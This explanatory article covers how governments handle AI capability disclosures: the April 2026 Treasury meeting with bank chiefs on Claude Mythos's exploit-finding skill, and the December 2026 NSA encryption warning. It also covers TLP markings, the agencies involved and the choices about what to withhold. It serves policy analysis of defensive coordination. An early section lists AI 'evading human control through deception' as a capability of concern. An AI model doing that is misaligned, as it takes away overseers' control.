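# Emergency government briefings on AI capabilities: who is told, what is withheld and how countries coordinate

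## What an emergency briefing on an AI capability is

An emergency briefing on an artificial intelligence (AI) capability is a meeting or message, outside the normal schedule, in which government officials warn the people who must act that an AI model can do something with wide consequences. It usually begins with a capability disclosure, in which an AI company tells a government what its model can do before anyone knows of any harm. Two prominent cases occurred in the United States in 2026. In April, officials met banks about Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic. In December, the National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, as PBS News reported in *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

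Such a finding becomes a matter for government when the risk is systemic, meaning that many organisations depend on the same thing and could fail together. Suppose a hundred water utilities each have a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, an average of one utility fails each year, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about one in 13 million. If the failures instead come from control software that all hundred share, and that software has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the average is still one failure a year, but there is a 1 percent chance that every utility fails at once, leaving no neighbour to help. A flaw that a model finds in shared software creates this kind of risk because the flaw is present wherever the software runs.

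There is less agreement on which capabilities deserve a report. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for a US reporting system, takes its definition from a 2023 executive order that has since been revoked. The order described high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The proposal is based on interviews with 66 experts, many of whom complained unprompted that such definitions are too vague. Under a vague rule, companies afraid of liability may flood officials with reports, while companies unsure of their legal protection may send none.

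### How a capability differs from an incident

Existing procedures mostly deal with incidents. US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate law or security policy. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) cites this definition. It is a voluntary guide for AI developers from the US standards institute (NIST), the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), and it lists three reporting steps: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories of AI incident: attacks on AI systems, and harm caused by an AI system's development, use or malfunction.

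If a developer's laboratory tests show that a model could break into pumping stations, the model fits neither category, because nobody has attacked it and it has harmed no one. A lawyer might read "imminently" broadly enough to cover the case, though an attacker would first have to get hold of such a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also separates capabilities from incidents. Its workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe incident reporting as a formal notice to an authority after the event and within a fixed period. They list "capabilities of concern" under the Forum's own information sharing, which is separate from mandatory reporting.

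Without an attacker or an event, officials lack the usual signal to act. They could instead agree on capability thresholds in advance, specifying who will do what if a model crosses one. But *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) warns that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block coordinated action.

The details of a capability are also more dangerous to share than those of an ordinary break-in. The facts most useful to a repair team (which product, which flaw, how the model exploited it) are the ones an attacker would want, whereas sharing an intruder's network addresses reveals little that others could use. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* argues that defenders can get ahead only while hostile actors either do not know that the capability exists or cannot reach a system that has it. It therefore proposes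 sharing information in a planned order with the people who need it, to give them the most time.

Checking is harder too, because the evidence comes from a model that outsiders cannot run unless the company lets them. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has had that access, tests models on small, undefended simulations of company networks, with the attacker already inside. UK AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved one network in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The institute noted that later versions of the same model can change its estimates, so a check may be out of date within months. The tests also don't show how the model would perform against a defended network, such as that of a bank with a security team watching.

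The company that informs a government has a financial interest in what it reports. Warning about its model's power also advertises the model, and the company may later sell the remedy. It also has reasons to keep quiet, such as liability or a delayed launch. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that what defenders know should not depend on voluntary disclosure by a single firm, and calls for reporting rules, secure channels and liability protection for developers who come forward. A commercial motive doesn't make a finding false, but it is a good reason to have someone else repeat the test.

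Keeping a finding secret helps only for a limited time, because rivals catch up. UK AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about level with Mythos Preview at cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Willison (2026) noted on 30 April, the same month as the bank meeting, that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and no developer can recall, follow later. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best of them 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured a longer gap for cyber skills alone. Planners should probably count on months of warning. A finding on an unreleased model may come with somewhat more if nobody steals the model, because both estimates compare models that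 outsiders can test.

### The bodies involved

An American AI company's main contact in government is a centre inside NIST, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*). It took its current name in the autumn of 2026, because the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The centre's published remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements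 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that have agreed to testing before release. For expertise it lacks, the centre can turn to a joint taskforce, TRAINS, which includes the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Institutes of Health and the NSA.

The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, collects foreign communications and helps protect the government's classified and military networks. Some of its work is public. NSA's *News & Highlights* carries advisories and a June 2026 statement by the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. CISA looks after civilian government networks and advises the owners of critical infrastructure. It can order civilian federal agencies to fix their systems, but most of what it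 sends to private companies is advice. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), in the White House, coordinates policy among these agencies and runs no networks of its own.

None of them knows an industry as well as its regulator does. Bank supervisors can compel banks to act, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is the federal lead for water. Companies also warn one another through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), one for each sector, such as FS-ISAC for finance and WaterISAC for water. An ISAC can reach security staff within hours, but only at organisations that have joined, and small organisations often have not.

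Britain divides the work in a similar way. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warns and advises organisations, while UK AISI tests models. UK AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Responsibilities remain unclear even for incidents that have already happened. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a workshop with more than 400 participants, listed the division of duties among developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

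### Classified information and the Traffic Light Protocol

Two separate systems limit who may receive a warning. One is classification, which has the force of law. US officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the harm its release could do to national security. Readers must have a security clearance, which requires a background investigation, sign a secrecy agreement and need to know the particular facts. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, limits classification to information the government owns, produces or controls. An NSA analysis of a company's laboratory result can therefore be classified, but the result itself does not become secret just because it is alarming.

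Few engineers at a water utility hold a security clearance. The order lets an agency head disclose classified information to uncleared people in an emergency, to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. A capability that nobody has used yet might not meet that standard. Agencies usually write a "tearline" instead, a version of the report for uncleared readers that leaves out the sensitive parts.

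The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) covers sensitive but unclassified information (INCIBE, *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*). FIRST (2022), an international association of security response teams, maintains the standard. The person who supplies the information picks one of four markings, and anyone who wants to share it more widely than the marking allows has to ask that person. No statute enforces the markings, but they work because people who break them stop receiving warnings.

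| Marking | How far a recipient may pass the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | To nobody outside the particular meeting or exchange |
| TLP:AMBER | Within the recipient's organisation and to its clients, if they need to know; AMBER+STRICT stops at the organisation |
| TLP:GREEN | Within the recipient's community, such as the security staff of one sector, but not on public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | To anyone |

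Under Enel CERT's *Traffic Light Protocol*, recipients may not share RED information with anyone outside the conversation in which they heard it. An executive who hears a RED briefing therefore cannot repeat it to the engineer who would make the repair.

### The five decisions

Between a company's first call and the public announcement, somebody has to settle five things.

1. Whom does the company tell first? *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* would have the "finder" of a capability report to a single government "coordinator", who passes serious reports to "defenders" able to act on them. The model is coordinated disclosure in computer security, where those who can repair a flaw hear of it before the public does.
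2. Who checks the claim? Checkers need access to the model, knowledge of the system at risk and some independence from the company.
3. Whom do officials convene? A convening calls the organisations of an affected sector together to hear the warning and agree on action.
4. What do officials withhold, from whom and for how long? They may hold a tiered briefing, which gives each group the detail it needs in order to act, or agree an embargo, which keeps the finding secret until a set date.
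5. When and how do they tell the public and other governments? Allies may run the same equipment, and *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that their defenders will need the very capabilities that governments want to restrict.

A hypothetical case shows how each answer limits the next. A developer testing an unreleased model finds that it can take control of one make of pump controller. Nine hundred American water utilities use the device, as do several hundred in Canada and Britain. The developer calls CAISI and asks for an embargo, so that nobody outside the US government and the manufacturer hears of the finding until a fix exists. If the developer had called the NSA instead, analysts there might have combined the finding with intelligence about foreign hackers, and the utilities could not have read the resulting report.

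CAISI can keep the matter unclassified, but it owns no pump controllers, so it has to bring in the manufacturer to check the claim. Nine days of tests confirm that the attack works, but only on older devices, which cuts the list of utilities at risk from 900 to 300. By then the manufacturer has a software update ready.

CISA, the EPA and WaterISAC now plan a call with the 300. A RED marking would stop managers from telling their own engineers, so the organisers choose AMBER. Three hundred organisations will not keep a secret for long, and the organisers therefore leave out how the attack works. The notice to utilities, marked TLP:AMBER, reads:

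> Controllers with software older than version 7 can accept commands from an intruder through the maintenance connection. Disconnect it today, install version 7.2 by Friday, and report unexplained restarts to WaterISAC.

The public version, marked TLP:CLEAR, gives the same warning with less in it:

> Water utilities should take pump controllers off the internet where they can and install current updates. Officials know of no attacks.

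In the encryption case, US agencies similarly issued a general joint statement alongside detailed NSA guidance for the most sensitive networks (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

In the invented case, the AMBER notice doesn't name the flaw, but any engineer who reads it, or anyone they forward it to, will know which connection to examine. The officials can expect a few days of secrecy at most, so they need to have the public statement ready before the call begins. They also need to warn Canada and the NCSC by then, or British utilities may learn of the problem from the press. But the embargo agreed on the first day forbids that warning until the update exists, so the allies hear nothing during the nine days of testing and have only hours to find their own older controllers before 300 American utilities join the call.

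## The bank meeting on Claude Mythos, April 2026

On Tuesday 7 April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury in Washington to discuss Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced the same day. The officials wanted the banks to take the model seriously and to look for weaknesses in their own systems. By all accounts, they had no particular flaw for the banks to repair.

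### What Anthropic said about the model

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that turned out to be unusually good at computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that, in the company's own tests, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to.

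Mythos Preview improved more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced working attacks 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an attack in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. Anthropic had not trained the model for any of this. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers could expect their models to reach it too.

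None of the published examples involved a bank's own systems. The closest was a browser attack that let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

Anthropic wrote that before the announcement it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities", and an Anthropic official told CNBC that the discussions included CISA and CAISI, according to MPA's *Powell, Bessent convene banks over AI concerns*. The public also had some warning in late March, when an unpublished blog post about Mythos leaked through what Anthropic called human error, and shares in cybersecurity companies fell.

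### What officials confirmed and what others said

The Treasury did not announce the meeting. Bloomberg first reported it on Thursday 9 April, and officials then confirmed parts of the story. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox News that Bessent had brought the bankers to the Treasury "along with Jay Powell" and gone through the cyber risks, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). A Treasury spokesperson said that Bessent had called the meeting to start a coordinated approach to rapid developments in AI, and that more meetings with regulators and institutions would follow, PYMNTS's *Feds Warn Major Banks of Anthropic Mythos Cyber Threat* reported. The Federal Reserve declined to comment.

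On 13 April, three days after Hassett had spoken of "a sense of urgency", Bessent played down the meeting. "It wasn't really to sound the alarm, it got overdramatized," he told Semafor (*Bessent*, 2026). He said the chief executives happened to be in town and he had wanted their thoughts on the way forward.

Anonymous sources gave reporters the names of those invited. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) named five chief executives: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. Regulators class all the summoned banks as systemically important, meaning trouble at any one could spread through the financial system. Most of the executives were already in Washington for a board meeting of the Financial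 Services Forum, which lobbies for the biggest lenders. According to OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks*, one person told CNBC that the executives had a dinner early that week when the call to the Treasury came.

The fullest account of what the officials told the bankers also comes from anonymous sources. *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Insurance Journal, cites them as saying that the officials raised no specific threat and encouraged the banks to run Mythos against their own systems. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the whole financial system and unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court.

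The accounts agree on who called the meeting, where, and why the bankers were nearby, but differ on how worried the officials were. Convenience may well explain the day and the place, but not why the head of the central bank came at short notice to talk about one company's software. Bessent also had a reason to sound calm by 13 April, since a Treasury secretary who sounds alarmed about banks can make depositors and investors nervous.

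### Project Glasswing

Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. It gave access through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that would use the model to find and repair flaws before others had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorgan. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output.

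It was unclear who would decide when to lift the restriction. Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out", but Anthropic said any wider release of such models would depend on progress on safeguards to detect and block dangerous outputs.

Dimon, who missed the meeting, ran the only bank that was in the programme from the start. By 13 April, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were also testing the model, according to Insurance Journal's sources. Wells Fargo was the only one of the six banks not named.

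A bank that has the model can use it to search its own in-house software for flaws, which nobody outside is likely to do for it. With only the warning, a bank can still install updates faster, retire old machines and limit who can log in to each system. Having the model makes less difference for software that both banks buy from the same supplier, because both receive the supplier's fixes.

Those repairs came slowly, however. According to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software by 22 May. Anthropic had separately scanned open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers. The maintainers had repaired 75, and some had asked the company to slow down. So even a bank without Mythos urgently had to prepare to test and install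 an unusual number of updates.

### Smaller banks and other sectors

The United States has thousands of banks, and the officials called in only a handful. Community banks had to find information themselves. Their association, ICBA, approached members of Project Glasswing as well as the Treasury and the White House, and set up a task force and advisory group of nearly 100 bankers from 39 states. A small bank typically rents its main software from a supplier and has no code of its own to scan, so it most needed a plain notice about updates and assurance that its supplier had access to the model.

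Other industries waited longer for access. On 2 June, eight weeks after the meeting, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic acknowledged that the first group had not represented power, water, healthcare and communications well. The new organisations had to meet its security requirements before they could start. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI's comparable model, GPT-5.5, had been generally available for more than a month. Much of the head start the programme was meant to give defenders had gone before many water and power companies could use it.

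Anthropic expanded access to its most capable models in October, when it let qualifying security teams apply for one of three access levels.

### How Canada and Britain responded, and what supervisors asked of banks

Canada's finance ministry and central bank met bank executives within days, on Friday 10 April, and a ministry spokesperson confirmed that they had discussed Anthropic's model.

Britain took longer and put more in writing. The Bank of England planned its own meeting with the heads of banks and insurers, according to a Telegraph report that Bloomberg cited. On 15 May the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, published a joint statement. The text, on the website of the FCA, contains instructions that a bank's staff could act on:

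- Boards should understand the risk well enough to set direction, and should budget for replacing systems that their makers no longer support.
- Firms should be able to rank and repair large numbers of flaws faster than before, with automation where that is sensible.
- They should know which outside software they depend on, including open-source code, and be ready to repair it at scale.
- They should limit the ways into their networks and be able to recover quickly from an attack.

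The authorities added that they did not intend to create new expectations. Lawyers still told clients to take the statement seriously. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) called it a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply the existing rules. A bank that ignored the statement would break no new rule, but after a breach it would struggle to claim that it had not been warned. British supervisors returned to the subject in December because of encryption.

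In the United States, the complaint was that supervisors were asking for less. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Bessent on 3 June that he and the banking agencies had "merely convened a meeting" and asked Anthropic for access. In the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she also criticized a rule that two bank regulators had proposed in October 2025, before anyone outside Anthropic knew of Mythos. The rule would let examiners act against a weakness only if it was "likely" to do material harm to the bank's finances. Warren argued that a flaw that somebody has found but nobody has exploited might not meet that test. She opposes the administration's bank deregulation in general, but this objection is hard to dismiss because a capability disclosure comes before any known harm.

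The Treasury took on a larger role over the following months. Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that Bessent helped shape an executive order setting up a voluntary review of advanced models and putting the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for cyber threats.

### The meeting judged by the five decisions

Anthropic first told CISA and CAISI, which know about cyberattacks and AI models but do not supervise banks. According to Mueller's unnamed sources, Treasury Secretary Bessent became more active after financial institutions warned that advanced models could endanger critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems. One of these, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and the private alternatives cannot handle all of its traffic. Telling two specialist agencies was a reasonable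 start, provided that one of them then told the regulators of each exposed industry. The financial sector got a meeting within hours of the announcement, but nothing similar seems to have happened for water or power.

Verification was the weakest part of the episode. A week after the meeting, the Treasury was still seeking access to the model it had warned the banks about. Britain's AI Security Institute published the first detailed public test by a government body later in April, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a 32-step attack on an undefended simulated network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Epoch AI reviewed about fifteen sets of tests in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* and judged the model a major advance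 in writing attacks.

Anthropic's count of serious flaws needed some correction. By late May, reviewers, nearly all of them at independent security firms, had examined 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. About 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were confirmed as high or critical. Officials could not have known this in April, but they were asking for so little that a mistake would have done little harm. A bank that searches its own code for flaws gains something even if the warning proves exaggerated. Officials would have needed much better evidence to ask banks to disconnect a payment system.

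The officials convened the banks whose failure would hurt the most people. That makes sense for a first conversation, and the Treasury promised more conversations, but it was a poor way to reach everyone who runs the same software.

The officials seem to have had few secrets to keep. Anthropic withheld the dangerous details because more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. It followed the usual practice in computer security, with a limit of 90 days plus a further 45 after it reported each flaw to the software's maker. For some flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that it could later prove it already had the details. In effect, a private company controlled how long the details stayed secret and who could see them in the meantime.

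Anthropic told the public about the model on the day of the meeting, which spared the officials a difficult choice. They had no statement of their own ready about the banks. Allied governments could read the public announcement, and Britain's testers had access to the model within weeks. Companies abroad were at a greater disadvantage because all eleven named partners were American.

### Was a fast, small meeting the right choice?

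The argument for acting quickly is that attackers could also read Anthropic's announcement, and rival models were on the way. A chief executive can free money and staff in an afternoon, whereas a security manager may have to spend weeks asking for them. Treasury and Federal Reserve officials had also called bank chiefs together in 2008, over failing firms. With only six people invited, the bankers could speak frankly about their own weak points and those of the Federal Reserve's payment systems, which would have been unwise on a conference call with the whole industry.

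News of the closed meeting leaked within two days. The leak did little direct damage, because the model was already public and the officials had apparently not mentioned any flaw that an attacker could use. For the same reasons, the bankers probably learned little that they could have traded on, although the fall in share prices after the March leak shows that news of this kind does move markets. The main harm was public confusion, since people first heard of the meeting from anonymous sources, and then heard one official call it urgent and another call it overdramatised. A two-sentence statement, agreed before the meeting and published afterwards, would have prevented most of that.

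A more serious failing is that no written guidance came with the warning. A week later, Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) relied on press reports to tell the law firm's clients what the meeting had been about. The firm added its own advice on faster updates, riskier suppliers, tighter access and better detection of intruders, and noted that none of it was new. Familiar advice is still worth repeating when a regulator can say which parts have become urgent, even though officials might reply that banks already knew it. Written guidance also reaches more people than a conversation among chief executives. The British statement contains nothing that an attacker could use, so secrecy was no reason to avoid putting guidance in writing. That statement took more than five weeks to appear, so a fair compromise would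 have been a single page from the Treasury on 8 April, sent to every bank through its regulator or through FS-ISAC.

The company also had its own interest at stake, and some sceptics dismissed the limited release from the start as fearmongering or marketing, as Sorkin (2026) noted in *Bessent and Powell’s A.I. Anxiety*. Among bankers, Dimon made the complaint most sharply. At an event in November he compared paying for frontier AI to defend against cyber threats to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists", the Financial Times reported on 6 December, citing people familiar with the matter. Executives at two other large banks told the newspaper that they shared his resentment, according to Wisevoter's *JPMorgan's Dimon Likens AI Protection to Arsonist's Extinguisher* (2026). The head of one bank said it had moved to cheaper models for almost everything except repairing the weaknesses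 that the leading AI companies had exposed. Those companies can charge the most for that repair work.

Anthropic has a decent answer to part of this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed to steps that were "pro-safety and commercially costly", such as postponing a launch to allow more security work. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security groups, on top of the free use. The comparison with arson is unfair in one respect, because Anthropic did not create the flaws. One of them had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. But Anthropic did build a tool that makes such flaws much easier to find and exploit, and it then charged for the use of similar tools in defence. Dimon's complaint about who should pay gives no reason to think that the warning was false, and the British tests suggest that it was broadly true.

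The officials could have kept more distance from Anthropic. By urging banks they regulate to run Mythos, they in effect recommended one company's product on the day it launched. They could instead have asked banks to search their own code with the best model they could get and let them choose the supplier, though that choice would have been narrow for the first few weeks. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run work on this scale. Such a body could test a model before officials repeat a company's claims about it. It could also decide which water utility or community bank gets access next, without having a product to sell them.

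## The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA told the owners of America's most sensitive computer networks to replace their encryption faster, because AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the methods in use. Unlike the bank meeting in April, this warning was based on a definite finding. The government and the companies withheld most of it, including the names of the affected algorithms.

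The NSA's advice concerns public-key cryptography. Two computers that have never been in contact use it to agree on a secret key, and software makers use it to sign updates so that a device can recognise a forgery. It depends on calculations that are easy to do and, as far as anyone knows, impractical to undo. RSA, which dates from the 1970s, is based on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and gives similar protection with much shorter keys, so most browsers and phones use it by default. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, but people trust them because decades of attempts to solve them have failed.

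A large enough quantum computer could solve both. NIST therefore published post-quantum cryptography standards in 2024 as replacements. The two main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

### From the summer to 5 December

The private reports began in the summer. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei names no sources for this. The companies have not published the dates of their discoveries, so it is unclear whether they had already found the weaknesses behind the December warning.

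The Trump administration then asked the companies to pause this work. Sources told Reuters that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November, according to the Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The Information, a technology news site, revealed OpenAI's pause on 30 November. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography, and said that such a breakthrough could "melt the internet", in a passage quoted in int08h's blog post *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026). Reuters' sources said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, but VandeHei thought it unclear whether all of them had.

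On the same Monday, 30 November, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards, found by unreleased models. *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the company published four papers on the lattice mathematics. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, explained in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that an attacker would need a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe". Anthropic still said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. It published the papers during its reported pause.

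The NSA issued its warning two days later, sooner than even the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. In a press release, the agency told owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography. In the accompanying advisory, it told them to list the public-key algorithms they use and decide what to do about equipment that cannot be updated. Existing deadlines explain some of the hurry. Otto (2026) noted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. An executive order earlier in the year had also moved the federal deadline for finishing the change from 2035 to 2030.

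The NSA, CISA and ONCD published a separate joint statement the same day. Late that night, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly urged organisations to adopt the new standards "as soon as possible". Their statement followed private briefings on the discoveries, according to *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* (Sabin and Olson, 2026). Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, wrote on X: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal."

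By Saturday 5 December, officials and companies were trying to calm people down. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. According to the companies, the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, had nothing to do with the lattice papers and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when" and would not publish their methods. They would move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

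Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the administration's AI task force, said in a separate statement that it was critical for the companies to act responsibly, as they had promised in the White House Accord, and that their cooperation with the government was essential to national security. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying that "bank accounts are not being drained".

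### One threat, two descriptions

The NSA said in its 2 December release that the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The NSA also signed the joint statement, which said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use.

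The joint statement ruled out only a threat that was both "immediate and widespread". This left open the possibility of an attack that already works against a few targets, or one that will work against everyone in some years' time. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda leaned towards the first possibility, suggesting that an attack might be barely practical, so that few organisations could afford to run it until somebody improved it.

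This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how this could work. Breaking a key on a standard 256-bit elliptic curve should take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. A machine that did a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. If a discovery cut the work to 2<sup>80</sup> steps, the same machine would break a key in two weeks, or 26 keys a year. Cryptographers would call the curve broken, and an intelligence agency with such a machine could read the messages of a few chosen embassies. Almost no other target would be worth two weeks of the machine's time. If the discovery cut the work only to 2<sup>90</sup> steps, each key would take 39 years, and even the embassies would be safe for the moment.

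The audiences also differ in how long their secrets must last. Bellovin noted that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, while few people would care who read their shopping history after that long. Foreign agencies can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when they learn how, and the NSA said that adversaries were already collecting it. Anyone with long-lived secrets therefore needs to protect them today, even if the attack is a decade away. A shop that mostly handles card payments has much less to lose from recorded traffic, though it would still need new signatures before anyone could forge the old ones.

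Readers could not tell which of these situations they were in because the agencies left out the facts that would distinguish them. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, listed the missing facts as which algorithms are affected, how much of their safety margin has gone, and what an attack would cost. People therefore read the NSA's text in different ways, which Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, summarised as "All cryptography is broken", "Everything is fine" and "It depends". The trade press soon ran headlines such as Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026).

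The lattice papers made this worse. They concerned the standards the NSA was telling people to adopt, and Otto's report on the day of the warning presented them as what had led up to it. Anyone who believed the report had reason to delay adopting the standards, which is the opposite of what the NSA wanted. Anthropic and OpenAI denied the connection three days later. Their denial ruled out one explanation without helping an attacker much, so the agencies could probably have included it in their own statement on 2 December. They most likely left it out because they were in a hurry, as the warning came earlier than the companies had expected.

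### Working out the algorithms from the advice

Officials withheld the names of the weakened algorithms, but they could not give useful advice without saying what to replace and what to use instead. Within hours, outsiders were searching the advisory for clues. The advisory sorts the common algorithms roughly as follows.

| Treatment in the NSA's advisory | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Move to these | ML-KEM and ML-DSA |
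| Acceptable for now at the top of a chain of certificates | RSA with keys of 3,072 bits, or 2,048 for some older equipment; the elliptic curve P-384 |
| Look for these in particular | Elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521; EdDSA signatures; pairing-based cryptography; DSA; outdated forms of Diffie-Hellman |

Valsorda started with the last group. Its exclusion of P-384 and P-521 leaves P-256, one of the most widely used curves, on the list of things to look for. EdDSA in NIST's standards includes Ed25519, which uses another 256-bit curve, Curve25519. Pairing-based cryptography also mostly uses curves of about that size. DSA and the old Diffie-Hellman groups have nearly disappeared from the web. The list omits RSA, which the advisory recommends as a stopgap. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", while RSA and P-384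 might be adequate for now.

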